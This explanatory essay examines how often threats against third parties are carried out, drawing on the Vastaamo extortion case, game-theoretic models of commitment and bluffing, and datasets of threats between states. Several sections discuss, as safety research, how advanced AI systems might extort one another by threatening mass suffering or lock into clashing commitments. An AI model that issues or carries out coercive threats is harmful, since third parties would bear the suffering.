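# When Threats to Inflict Suffering Are Carried Out: The Evidence and What It Implies for Conflict Between AI Systems

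## What a threat against a third party is and how to count the ones carried out

A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless someone meets a demand. The threatener makes the threat, and the target is the person or group whose behaviour the threatener wants to change. Often the harm would fall on the target, as when a robber points a gun at a shopkeeper. But it can also fall on a third party, such as a hostage, a hospital patient or the inhabitants of a besieged city. Such a threat has force only because the target cares about those people or must answer for them. States, kidnappers and criminal gangs have long coerced others in this way, and some researchers fear that advanced AI systems in conflict with one another could do the same on a far larger scale. How much suffering would follow depends partly on how often threateners carry out their threats after the target refuses.

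Vastaamo, a private psychotherapy company in Finland, faced such a threat in October 2020. A hacker had copied its patient database two years earlier. According to KrebsOnSecurity, a news site on computer crime, someone using the name "ransom_man" demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about 450,000 euros, for not publishing the notes of patients' therapy sessions. The company would not pay. Ransom_man announced the release of 100 patient profiles every 24 hours until the company started talking again. Bitdefender's *Vastamo hacker says he doesn't care if therapy leaks drive patients to suicide* reported at the time that batches of records did go online, some with the content of therapy sessions.

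Ransom_man is the threatener here, Vastaamo is the target, and the patients are the third party. The demand is 40 bitcoin. The company's decision not to pay is a refusal, and paying all or part of the sum would have been a concession. Publishing records because of the refusal is follow-through.

The extortionist then wrote to the patients themselves, asking each for 200 euros within 24 hours and 500 euros after that, FBC News reported. Each patient was now both the target of the threat and the person who stood to suffer, so these threats no longer involved a third party.

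A Finnish appeals court sentenced Aleksanteri Kivimäki to six years and eleven months in prison for the break-in, the extortion and the publication. The sentence became final on 13 July 2026, when the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to Kaleva's *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026), a Finnish newspaper report. Kivimäki has denied the crimes throughout.

### Kinds of threat and kinds of victim

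Ransom_man was trying to make Vastaamo act, by paying, so the threat was compellent. If Ransom_man had instead threatened to publish the records if the company went to the police, the threat would have been deterrent, because its aim would have been to keep the company from acting. The threatened harm is the same in both cases, but the evidence differs. A compellent threat usually has a deadline, and when it passes the parties know whether the target gave in. When a deterrent threat works, the company does not call the police, and an outsider cannot tell whether the threat stopped it or whether it never meant to call.

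People also distinguish extortion from retaliation. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, defines extortion as threatening to leave someone worse off than they would be by default unless they hand over resources. Retaliation is harm in response to an uncooperative or harmful act. An ultimatum to an invading army to withdraw is therefore both compellent and retaliatory. According to the essay, the "default" is hard to define: a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency is technically extortion of a pure egoist, though it leaves most people better off. The distinction between compellent and deterrent threats is more useful for counting cases because it doesn't require judging who is in the right.

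It also matters who would be harmed. In the essay's basic example, Alice and Bob each start with 10,000 dollars. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her 500 dollars, and she says she will press it unless he pays her 1,000. If Bob considers only this encounter, he does better by paying whenever he thinks the chance that she will press the button is above 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 10,000 dollars is an average loss of 1,000.

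Suppose the button instead destroys the savings of a client whose money Bob manages. Bob has duties to the client and a reputation to lose, but he may still care only half as much about the client's loss as about his own. His threshold then rises to 20%. If the button destroys a stranger's savings, and Bob cares one-twentieth as much about that loss as about his own, the 10,000 dollars count as only 500 to him. He will refuse even if he is certain that Alice will press the button and the stranger will lose everything.

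Vastaamo's patients were in the target's charge, like Bob's client. Outsiders are in a weaker position, since often nothing ties the target to them except concern. If someone threatened to torture animals unless an animal charity paid, the charity would have no contract with the animals and no legal liability for them, so the threatener's only leverage would be that the charity cares about them. Whenever the victim is not the target, the harm has to be measured by what happens to the victim, because the target's own loss is a poor measure of it.

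### Where the question comes from

AI researchers took up the subject because of this kind of leverage. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on the problem, defined it in the 2017 talk *S-risks* as a risk of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* refers to suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", and the group has since explained that "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. A future with a billion planets, each with as much severe suffering as Earth has now, would meet the older definition, but perhaps not the newer one if that was roughly the future one expected anyway.

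DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. Some would be side effects of other projects, as the suffering of farm animals is a side effect of producing cheap meat. Others would happen without any agent causing them. In the rest, which DiGiovanni calls agential, an agent would cause suffering on purpose. Carried-out threats belong to this last group. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, an essay that lists open questions on the subject, calls threats one of the most plausible ways for s-risks to come about.

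Hardly any agent wants suffering for its own sake. But an agent with altruistic values, one that minds suffering wherever it occurs, can be threatened in the same way as the animal charity. Someone who wants its resources can threaten to create beings that suffer, or to hurt existing ones, without hating them. If the agent refuses and the threatener follows through, the result is the suffering the agent most wanted to prevent. The amount could be very large if the threatener has enough computing power and minds can run on computers. Philosophers dispute whether such minds could suffer at all.

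DiGiovanni gives two good general reasons for doubt: nobody has direct evidence of an s-risk, and most intelligent agents have reason to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. Carrying out a threat also tends to leave both sides worse off than a deal would have, so capable agents have a motive to avoid it. But people have had this motive throughout history and have still fought wars. In a later overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk named several ways capable agents could still end up in conflict, including misjudging each other's resolve and making incompatible commitments. It also acknowledged that some very smart people disagree about how likely such conflict is.

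Evidence about actual threats could help settle the matter, and Clifton (2020) proposed collecting it in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on destructive conflict among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton named four subjects for case studies: nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets. For each, researchers might ask what threateners lost and gained by making threats, what damage third parties suffered, what makes an agent more or less vulnerable, and what people have done to fight extortion. The agenda also discusses remedies such as surrogate goals, which are added to an agent to draw threats away from what its owner cares about.

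In the Vastaamo case, about 20 patients paid, by FBC News's count, so at the prices demanded the extortionist took in roughly 4,000 to 10,000 euros. The extortionist was sentenced to nearly seven years in prison. The records of about 33,000 third parties are now public. The extortion went ahead even though it turned out disastrously for everyone involved, including the extortionist.

Clifton was unsure how much such cases could reveal about dealings between AI systems, and thought they were most relevant where people still take part in the decisions. The list also has only one deterrent case, nuclear deterrence; the other three are mostly compellent. None of the cases involves a threatener that can prove to the target that it will follow through, which is one of the abilities Clifton expects AI to change. Nearer-term possibilities look more like the cases on the list. PromptRiskDB's *Coercion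 and Extortion*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI risks, mentions threats to reveal private information found through AI surveillance, and threats against AI systems that act on people's behalf.

### An accounting of harm

To compare records as different as these, it helps to break the total harm into parts:

total harm = (threats made × share refused × follow-through rate × harm per case) + harm done despite a concession

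The follow-through rate is the share of refused threats that the threatener then carries out. It covers only refused threats because paying does not always prevent the harm. A kidnapper, for example, may take the ransom and still kill the hostage.

In an invented set of 100 threats, the target gives in to 40 and refuses 60. The threatener does the harm after 20 of the refusals. The share of all threats carried out is 20 in 100, or 20%. The follow-through rate, which counts only threats the target refused, is 20 in 60, or 33%. If each carried-out threat hurts ten people, 200 people suffer. If threateners also hurt ten people in each of two cases where the target gave in, the total is 220.

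Both percentages are correct. The 20% is the one to use for predicting how many of next year's threats will end in harm, but a target deciding whether to refuse needs the 33%, or something close to it. If the highest risk the target could accept on the third party's behalf were 25%, for example, relying on the 20% would lead it to refuse when the risk was actually too high. It is often unclear which of the two percentages a published figure is.

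Even the 33% may be a poor guide for the target. Targets tend to refuse when they suspect a bluff, so the 40 who gave in may have faced more determined threateners. If those 40 had also refused, threateners could have carried out anywhere from 20 to 60 threats in total.

The formula also helps in judging whether targets should refuse more often. Suppose they refuse 80 threats out of 100 instead of 60, while the follow-through rate stays at one third. Then about 27 threats are carried out, up from 20. Refusing more often reduces the harm only if it also deters threats, and in this example it has to deter more than a quarter of them, because 75 threats would still lead to 20 being carried out. Evidence that refusal deters some threats would therefore not be enough to show that it protects third parties.

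Two of the terms are less reliable than they look. The number of "threats made" depends on what counts as one threat. According to Dark Reading's *Hacker sentenced after years of extorting psychotherapy patients*, the district court that first tried the Vastaamo case in 2024 found 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated blackmail and 20 completed ones. If each patient counts as a separate threat, about one threat in a thousand succeeded. If the demand on the company counts as a single threat, it was refused and at least partly carried out, so the follow-through rate was 100%. The second term, "harm per case", is an average, which a few enormous cases can dominate, as they would for s-risks. A follow-through rate drawn from thousands of small extortions is therefore weak evidence about the rare threat that accounts for nearly all the suffering, unless threateners treat large and small threats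 alike.

### Faults common to all the records

Successful threats tend to go unreported, because both the company that pays and the extortionist have strong reasons to keep quiet. Vastaamo has said that its chief executive concealed the 2018 breach for more than a year and a half. If the company had paid a ransom in that time, the public might never have heard of the case.

Bluffs can also go unreported, because someone who ignores a threat and comes to no harm may never mention it. According to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*, more than 24,000 people told the authorities that they had received a demand in the Vastaamo affair. The database held records on some 33,000 patients. It is unclear whether the remaining 9,000 received no message or deleted it, even though this was the largest criminal case in Finnish history by number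 of victims and police were actively looking for them.

The invented example shows how these gaps affect the figures. Suppose the record includes every carried-out threat, but only 10 of the 40 successes and 15 of the 40 bluffs.

| | All 100 threats | Threats on record |
|---|---|---|
| Target gave in | 40 | 10 |
| Target refused, threat carried out | 20 | 20 |
| Target refused, threat not carried out | 40 | 15 |
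| Carried out, as a share of all threats | 20% | 44% |
| Carried out, as a share of refused threats | 33% | 57% |

The missing successes inflate only the share of all threats that are carried out, while the missing bluffs inflate both figures and so do more to distort the estimate that a target needs. These are selection effects, distortions that arise because the recorded cases are those that people chose to start or failed to avoid.

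Harm may also have causes other than the threat. If five of the 20 third parties in the example would have been harmed anyway, because the threatener was careless or had always meant to hurt them, the true follow-through rate falls to 15 in 60, or 25%.

In the Vastaamo case, sources disagree about whether the threats against patients were carried out. The Record reports that patients' notes went online after many of them refused to pay, which would make the publication follow-through on a huge number of refused threats. The other accounts put the events in a different order. KrebsOnSecurity dates the upload of the whole database to 23 October 2020, two days after the demand on the company, and reports that ransom_man quickly deleted the file with the comment "whoops". FBC News calls the leak an accident and places it a day before the patients who paid did so. In that order, no patient's refusal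 caused the publication, and the 20 or so who paid got nothing for their money. A researcher relying on The Record alone could therefore record a follow-through rate near 100% for the threats against patients, while one relying on FBC News would record zero. The first threat, against the company, is also hard to count because the daily batches were follow-through but most of the 33,000 files seem to have been released by mistake.

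## Why a refused threat might be carried out, according to game theory

Hurting the third party after the target has refused does not bring in the money. It takes effort, can add years to a prison sentence, and uses up the hostage or secret that made the threat effective. Threateners sometimes do it anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has several explanations, and they imply very different rates at which refused threats are carried out.

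Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguishes two kinds of threat. In the first, the threatener only announces what they would do anyway, as when a country says it will fight if attacked. In the second, the threatener promises an act that they have no incentive to perform "either before the event or after". Schelling's examples of the second kind include threatening a costly strike over a few cents in wages and threatening massive retaliation for small encroachments.

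### The one-off threat

The puzzle can be stated precisely as a small game. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target concedes or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it. The table gives each outcome's value to each side, with the situation before any threat set at zero.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
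| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Target concedes | −5 | 5 |
| Target refuses, threatener follows through | −10 | −2 |
| Target refuses, threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

The threatener loses 2 in effort and risk by carrying out the threat. The −10 is the target's own loss. If the victim is a third party, this loss is only how much the target minds the harm.

One solves such a game by working backwards from the last decision. After a refusal, the threatener loses 2 by following through and nothing by dropping the threat, so it drops the threat. The target can foresee this. It would lose 5 by conceding and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has nothing to gain from making the threat.

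The game has another apparent solution, in which the threatener plans to follow through and the target gives in. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. If the target expects harm, it does better to concede and lose 5 than to refuse and lose 10, and if it concedes, the threatener never has to act on its plan. But if the target did refuse, the threatener would not carry out the threat. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, uses similar games to show how a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out such solutions. This concept, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced, requires each side's plan to be its best choice at every point in the game, including points that the players never reach.

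By this reasoning, the follow-through rate for one-off threats should be zero, and if making a threat takes any effort, there should be no threats. Vastaamo's extortionist made a threat and published records when the company refused, so the game must leave something out. It assumes that the threatener cannot bind itself in advance, that nobody will deal with it again, that both sides know all the payoffs, that the threatener gains nothing from the harm itself, and that nobody makes mistakes, and any of these assumptions can be false.

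### Commitment

Schelling's best-known answer is that people can deliberately give up their freedom to back down. For example, suppose a buyer values a house at 20,000 dollars but wants to pay only 16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider and will lose 5,000 dollars if the price goes above 16,000. Paying 17,000 would then cost the buyer 22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller can see the bet, so the seller's best choice is to accept 16,000.

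A threatener can use the same device. If it will forfeit a bond of 3 for dropping the threat, it does better to follow through and lose 2. It could also hand the job to an agent who earns a fee for carrying out the threat and bears none of the other losses. A target that understands this will concede, because conceding loses it 5 and refusing loses it 10. As Schelling pointed out, the more certain a threatener is to follow through, the less likely it is to have to. If every target understood and believed the commitment, and minded the harm more than the demand, threateners would win many concessions without ever inflicting the harm.

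Some targets will refuse anyway. They may not have heard of the commitment or may not believe it, or they may care too little about the third party to pay 5 for its safety. If a share *q* of targets concede, a committed threatener earns on average

5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2

per threat. This is positive once *q* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. At a concession rate of 40% the threatener gains 0.8 per threat, although 60% of its threats end in harm. Over 100 threats it earns 80, while the targets lose 800, of which 600 comes from the harm. A threatener that follows through on every refusal can therefore be making a sensible living, even if most of its targets refuse.

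By the same formula, committed threats would lose money if fewer than 2/7 of targets conceded, so targets could defend themselves collectively by refusing more often. But a target facing a committed threatener still does better by conceding, so each has a reason to leave the refusing to others. Until threateners noticed that more targets were refusing, they would also carry out more than 71% of their threats.

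Commitments may not hold. In the house example, the seller could look for the outsider and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling observed that after a refusal, the threatener and the target both have an interest in undoing the commitment, but they want to undo it in different ways and may fail to cooperate. People and nations also have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. Schelling concluded that who can do so, and how, is mainly an empirical question.

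A partial substitute is to divide the threat into small steps. The threatener loses little by carrying out each step, and the target can tell from the first few what to expect from the rest. Ransom_man, for example, announced a plan to publish 100 patient profiles a day. Dividing the threat makes it easier to believe, but the first victims suffer even if the target later gives in.

### Reputation

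A threatener who expects to make more threats can benefit from carrying out a refused one, because doing so makes later threats more believable. Schelling gives the example of a car insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can because it has to consider its reputation in later accidents.

In the game, 40% of later targets will concede if the threatener follows through now, and none will if it backs down. Following through therefore makes each later threat worth 0.8, and the threatener needs at least three of them to make up for the 2 it loses now. If it does not know how many threats it will make, following through is worthwhile only if the chance that each threat will be followed by another is more than 5/7, about 71%.

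Uncertainty about which threat will be the last helps make threats credible. If everyone knew which one was last, nobody would believe it, because the threatener would have no reputation left to protect. Carrying out the threat before it would then protect nothing either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier threat. Threats can also be credible if a few threateners are simply stubborn. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) mentions models in which even a small chance of meeting such a person lets others build up the power to commit.

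For a reputation to be useful, later targets must also learn what the threatener demanded and what it did when the target refused, and they must know they are dealing with the same threatener. An extortionist who uses a name once and drops it gains nothing from showing resolve under that name, except with the same target.

Threateners also need a reputation for sparing targets who concede, because a target concedes to prevent harm. If the chance of harm is *f* after a refusal and *h* after a concession, the target loses 10*f* on average by refusing and 5 + 10*h* by conceding. It should concede only if *f* exceeds *h* by more than one half. A kidnapper who kills one hostage in five after receiving the ransom therefore has to convince families that he would kill more than 70% of hostages if refused.

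### Private information

Carrying out a threat destroys 12, 10 for the target and 2 for the threatener, while a concession moves 5 from the target to the threatener. Even after the threatener has committed itself, both would prefer some concession to the harm. Why, then, do they fail to agree on one? Fearon asked the same question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In one example, two states are dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war at a cost of 20 dollars to each, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth 30 dollars to each state, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30 dollars.

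Fearon's first explanation is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July 1914 that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where a senior official had written three days earlier that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia had a motive to sound determined whether or not it was. If tough words alone could win concessions, every state would use them, so they don't show which states are determined.

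In the threat game, the hidden fact may be how much the target cares about the third party. Some targets would lose 10 if the threatener hurt the third party, and others only 4. The threatener is committed to carrying out refused threats but cannot tell the two groups apart. If it demands slightly less than 4, every target gives in. If it demands slightly less than 10, only the first group gives in, and the threatener has to carry out the threat when the others refuse. The higher demand gains more on average whenever the first group makes up over half of all targets. If they are 60%, it brings in about 5.2 per threat instead of 4, and 40% of the threats end in harm. Targets who care less cannot get a lower demand by saying so, because those who care more would say the same.

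States can make their words more believable by mobilising troops or taking a public position that would be humiliating to abandon. But as Fearon points out, a signal distinguishes determined states from others only if the others would hesitate to send it, and actions that create a real risk of war meet this condition well. Trying to prove resolve can therefore make war more likely.

Fearon's second explanation is that the parties may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. The kidnapper may then kill the prisoner even though both would prefer a release. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thought that side payments or lotteries could usually solve that problem. Clifton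 adds simulated conflict as another way to allocate such things.

### Spite, profit and error

Some people would accept a loss to hurt a person who has defied them. If revenge is worth more to the threatener than the 2 it loses by carrying out the threat, it will follow through even on a one-off threat with no audience. Because such spite makes threats credible, a threatener who doesn't feel it may pretend to. Schelling thought this pretence came most easily to people who really were vengeful. In bargaining experiments, some people similarly turn down a small share of the money, which leaves both sides worse off. Conceding protects the third party if the threatener is angry only at being refused, but it may not if the threatener hates the target or the third party.

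The threatener may also profit from the harmful act. An army that threatens to destroy a town might want the land cleared. If the target would concede up to 10 to save the town, the outcome depends on how much the army values the destruction. If the destruction is worth 3 to the army, a concession worth 5 will still stop it. If it is worth 6, the army has to demand more than 6, but the two sides can still reach a deal. If it is worth more than 10, no concession the target is willing to make will save the town, and the army is closer to announcing the destruction than threatening it.

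Finally, the threatener may follow through by mistake. It may have committed itself to carrying out the threat because it was sure the target would give in. An agent may carry out the threat because an order to cancel it never arrived, or the threatener may lose control of what it was using as leverage, as ransom_man seems to have done with most of the Vastaamo files. Mistakes can happen whether or not a threat is credible, so a threatener that holds hostages or stolen records is dangerous even if it doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

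### Bluffing and the gravity of the threat

The target of a threat often cannot tell which kind of threatener it faces. Slantchev's lecture describes a "weak" challenger, who would lose 12 by attacking and 10 by giving up, and a "tough" one, who would lose only 1 by attacking. War never occurs if the defender knows which one it faces, because it stands firm against the weak challenger, who therefore never starts a crisis, and yields to the tough one. If the defender does not know, war can occur.

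The threat game can include this uncertainty. Resolute threateners lose nothing by following through, so they always carry out a refused threat. Bluffers would lose 2 by following through, as before, but only 1 by backing down, a small loss from embarrassment or wasted effort, so they always back down.

If fewer than half of all threats were real, the target would lose less than 5 on average by refusing. It would always refuse, and bluffers would stop because each attempt cost them 1. If more than half were real, it would always concede, and anyone with the opportunity would start to bluff. The balance lies where the target is indifferent:

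follow-through rate × harm threatened = cost of conceding

The follow-through rate is therefore the loss from conceding divided by the harm, here 5/10, or 50%. The bluffers must also be indifferent between threatening and keeping quiet, which happens when one target in six concedes, since a one-in-six chance of gaining 5 offsets a five-in-six chance of losing 1. Game theorists call this balance a mixed equilibrium.

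Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that a threat works only if the opponent thinks violence sufficiently likely and fighting would be sufficiently unpleasant compared with conceding. In his formula, more of one can make up for less of the other. The worse the harm, the less likely it has to seem, so a threat can still work when more of those making it are bluffing.

The next table compares two levels of harm among 600 people who could make a threat, 12 of whom are resolute.

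| | Harm of 10 | Harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats by resolute threateners | 12 | 12 |
| Threats by bluffers | 12 | 108 |
| Target concedes | 4 | 20 |
| Target refuses | 20 | 100 |
| Threatener follows through | 10 | 10 |
| Follow-through rate | 50% | 10% |
| Total harm | 100 | 500 |

Graver threats are more often bluffs, but they are no less dangerous. The resolute make the threat whether it is milder or graver, so the number carried out stays at 10, and each graver one does five times the damage. The follow-through rate falls only because more bluffers make threats.

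The result is worse for third parties. A victim may suffer 50 while the target minds this only as much as a loss of 10. The follow-through rate depends on the target's concern, so it settles at 50%. Each refusal then leads to an average of 25 in suffering for the victim, which the target minds only as much as a loss of 5. The model implies that the less a target cares about the victim, the larger the share of threats it receives that are real, because bluffers have less to gain from threatening it.

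These conclusions assume that targets know roughly how common resolute threateners are but can't tell which ones they are, that the two sides will have no later dealings, that conceding prevents the harm, and that bluffers can easily imitate a serious threat. Anyone can write a letter about a bomb, but taking hostages is difficult, and someone who has done it has already shown a good deal of resolve. The formula also fails for very grave threats. If 12 of 600 people are resolute, or 2%, a target threatened with a harm above 250 concedes every time, even if all 600 make the threat, so there are no refusals from which to measure a follow-through rate.

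If the penalty for backing down rises from 1 to 3, it exceeds the loss from following through, and the former bluffers will now carry out their threats. Leaders can raise this penalty themselves by making threats in public. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) models crises in which a leader who backs down suffers such a penalty at home, called an "audience cost". In the model, the most determined challengers threaten and then act, while less determined ones either make no threat or make one to test the other side and withdraw if it stands firm.

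### When both sides commit

Targets can bind themselves too. If the target has visibly lost the ability to concede before anyone threatens it, the threatener can only lose 2 by making a threat, so it has no reason to make one. If the threatener binds itself first, the target concedes. But if both bind themselves without knowing that the other has, the threatener has to follow through and the target has to refuse. This is the worst outcome for both, −10 for the target and −2 for the threatener.

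The standard model is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 10 in a crash. If they cannot coordinate, the mixed equilibrium has each driving on 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a similar contest in which two people decide whether to claim an asset worth *V*, and each loses *c* if they fight over it. Each claims it with probability *V*/(*V* + *c*). If the asset is worth 99 and each would lose 1 in a fight, they fight about 98% of the time. How often rivals fight therefore depends heavily on how much they would lose by fighting compared with the value of the prize.

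Schelling imagined people who bargain by letter and are bound by their offers as soon as they sign. Two letters can cross in the post, and then no deal is possible. Someone known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no letter can reach them in time to deter them. Later theorists found that the outcome depends on whether commitments can be undone. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's review, when both sides know what they would each lose by backing out, commitments typically change who gets what but waste nothing. In *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, Dutta studies the case in which neither side knows this when it makes its demand. Each may then make an aggressive demand in the hope that the other will find it easier to give way.

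Some AI researchers worry that advanced systems would face a severe form of this problem. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and do not care whether someone's bad behaviour created the choice. Such an agent gives in to a committed threat whenever resisting would be worse. It and its rivals therefore each want to commit first, which pushes them to bind themselves early, when they have thought little and know little about each other. Two AI systems might each commit to punishing bullies but disagree slightly about which demands count as bullying, and then be unable to back down when they met years later.

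One objection is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would see this coming. Kokotajlo replied that an agent may have to decide before it has become that clever, and that a system able to rewrite its own code could make commitments no human can. He was not certain that the problem was a big one. A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligent system could avoid the problem by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim was that the proposed method might keep the clash from becoming a disaster if the two sides' commitments overlap only a little.

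Clifton notes that close mutual observation can both discourage and encourage commitments. A country under observation will find it hard to build a doomsday device in secret, so two countries are less likely to build them at the same time. But a driver has little reason to throw out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it. Whether transparency helps may depend on whether each side can see a commitment coming in time to respond.

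### What the models cannot settle

These models can produce any follow-through rate from zero to 100%, depending on their assumptions. They can't be used to estimate how many threateners are resolute, how many expect to threaten again, or how many can bind themselves. Even someone who knew all the payoffs might be unable to predict the rate, because many games have several equilibria. Myerson imagines two islands whose people play the same game every day. On one island they expect friendliness from each other and earn 50 each, and on the other they expect aggression and earn 20 each. Extortion might likewise be common in one country and disappear in another simply because people in the first expect targets to pay.

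Records of real threats can help distinguish between these explanations. If reputation is the main motive, follow-through should be more common among threateners who keep a recognisable name, and rare when a threat is secret or the threatener's last. Spite would lead threateners to carry out secret threats too. If threateners profit from the harm itself, they should often inflict it even after being paid. Under the bluffing model, the rate of follow-through should fall as the threatened harm grows relative to the demand.

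Selection effects complicate such tests, as Fearon's 1994 model shows. When everyone can see that a state cares strongly about an issue, only determined challengers threaten it. Its warnings to these challengers will fail more often than its warnings to others, even though its own resolve is greater. A researcher who looked only at recorded crises might conclude that a strong interest makes a state's warnings less convincing.

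People may also behave differently from the players in the models. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to a minimum share. A purely selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both could commit at the same time, proposers did so as well, although in theory they had no reason to. Their commitments rarely conflicted, because both sides again chose roughly equal shares, and in the late rounds almost no money was lost. An even split is an obvious compromise for two strangers dividing a gift, but extortion may have no such compromise, because the target may think the only fair payment is nothing.

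## Records of threats between states

Threats between states are better documented than most extortion because governments make many of them in public, and historians can often read later what leaders said in private. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one or more states demanded something of another and threatened military force if it refused.

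### Which threats the list includes

Sechser's list includes only threats that explicitly demand a material change. It omits the 1950 warning by Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that the United States should not cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed and there was nothing to reverse. It also omits threats that follow a seizure. If a state occupies a disputed island and then warns the previous owner not to retake it, the warning is deterrent because it asks the owner to do nothing.

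The threat had to pass from one government to another, though heads of state did not have to deliver it. Robert Kennedy's warning to the Soviet ambassador during the Cuban missile crisis counts because the Soviets believed the president stood behind it. Threats against rebels and terrorist groups do not count, and neither do threats between states already at war. Excluding wartime threats removes many of those that most directly affect civilians, such as an army's ultimatum to a city under siege.

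Sechser's dataset includes threats that look insincere in hindsight. Some threateners never meant to act, and others probably meant to attack however the target responded, as some scholars believe the United States did with Iraq in 2003. Including the bluffs lowers the apparent follow-through rate. The attacks planned in advance raise it, because they count as follow-through even though the target's refusal did not cause them.

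More than 90% of the episodes appeared in newspapers or other public news sources at the time. A warning that an ambassador delivered in private and the government then quietly dropped is much less likely to be on the list. Few of the threats had an explicit deadline, so it can be harder than in a ransom case to tell when the target has refused.

### How often the target gave in

Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. The rate varies a good deal with the circumstances.

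| Threats | Episodes | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| With a show of force | 162 | 50.0% |
| Without a show of force | 48 | 12.5% |
| Threatener spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatener spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatener had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18.2% |
| All other episodes | 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatener was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Threatener was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

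A show of force means that the threatening state mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres. We would expect the large difference between threats with and without one if costly signals make threats believable. But governments that send troops may also be the ones that care most about the dispute, and troops at the border make an attack easier as well as more believable. The comparison cannot separate these explanations.

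Other researchers get different success rates from the same data by defining success differently. In the master's thesis *Democracies and compellence*, Terpstra (2020) counts each threatener in a coalition separately, which turns the 210 episodes into 242 pairs of threatener and target. Terpstra treats a threat as a failure if the target lost 100 people or more, even if it then gave in, because a threat is supposed to make fighting unnecessary. By this definition, 105 pairs (43.4%) were at least partial successes, including 93 (38.4%) that were full successes.

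Sechser's later work with Matthew Fuhrmann also strictly distinguishes a successful threat from a successful war. *Standoffs*, a chapter in their 2017 book on nuclear coercion, counts the American ultimatum to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War as a clear failure, although the United States won the war. A definition like this lowers the recorded success rate of threats without any change in how targets behaved.

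Estimates of how often American coercion succeeds can depend heavily on such choices. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) concluded that it failed as often as it succeeded between 1991 and 2018. Cebul cites a review of 15 prominent American cases that found no complete successes. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain put the American success rate at 55% during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser points out that this count rests on only 19 cases. Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes, including a 1953 nuclear ultimatum to China that may never have reached Beijing. Reclassifying the three cuts the Cold War rate to 27%, which removes the apparent decline.

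### How often states carried out refused threats

Sechser's dataset records both whether the target complied and whether the threatener used force. The article does not combine the two, and nobody seems to have published a follow-through rate based on them, but Terpstra's summary figures allow a rough estimate.

Of the 242 pairs, 137 were failures. The target lost at least 100 people in about 58 pairs (24%). Terpstra counts all of these as failures, so the follow-through rate among failures is 42%. A few of those 58 targets had given in, at least in part. The average and spread of the compliance scores in the thesis imply that there were two to five. Without them, the rate is about 41%.

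This estimate is too low because it ignores attacks that killed fewer than 100 people, but it may also be inflated because it counts a war fought by three allies three times. There are 32 more pairs than episodes, and if all of these duplicates came from deadly cases, the rate per episode would be only about 25%. That is an extreme assumption, because it would mean that at most two deadly cases in more than 80 years had a single threatener. So states probably carried out at least a third of the threats that targets refused, and perhaps half or more if smaller attacks count.

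Giving in usually prevented an attack. Of the roughly 110 targets that complied at least partly, no more than five lost 100 or more people, and some of those may have fought first and complied later. But conceding did not protect targets from new demands, which the dataset counts as new episodes. For example, Britain and France threatened Germany several times over reparations after the First World War.

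An older set of cases gives a similar figure using a different method. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which a challenger threatened a weaker state and a defender then threatened the challenger to protect the weaker state. Fearon used these cases to test the crisis model described earlier because they record whether the challenger acted and whether the defender then fought. By Huth and Russett's count, the defender's threat deterred the challenger in 34 crises and failed in the other 24, or 41%.

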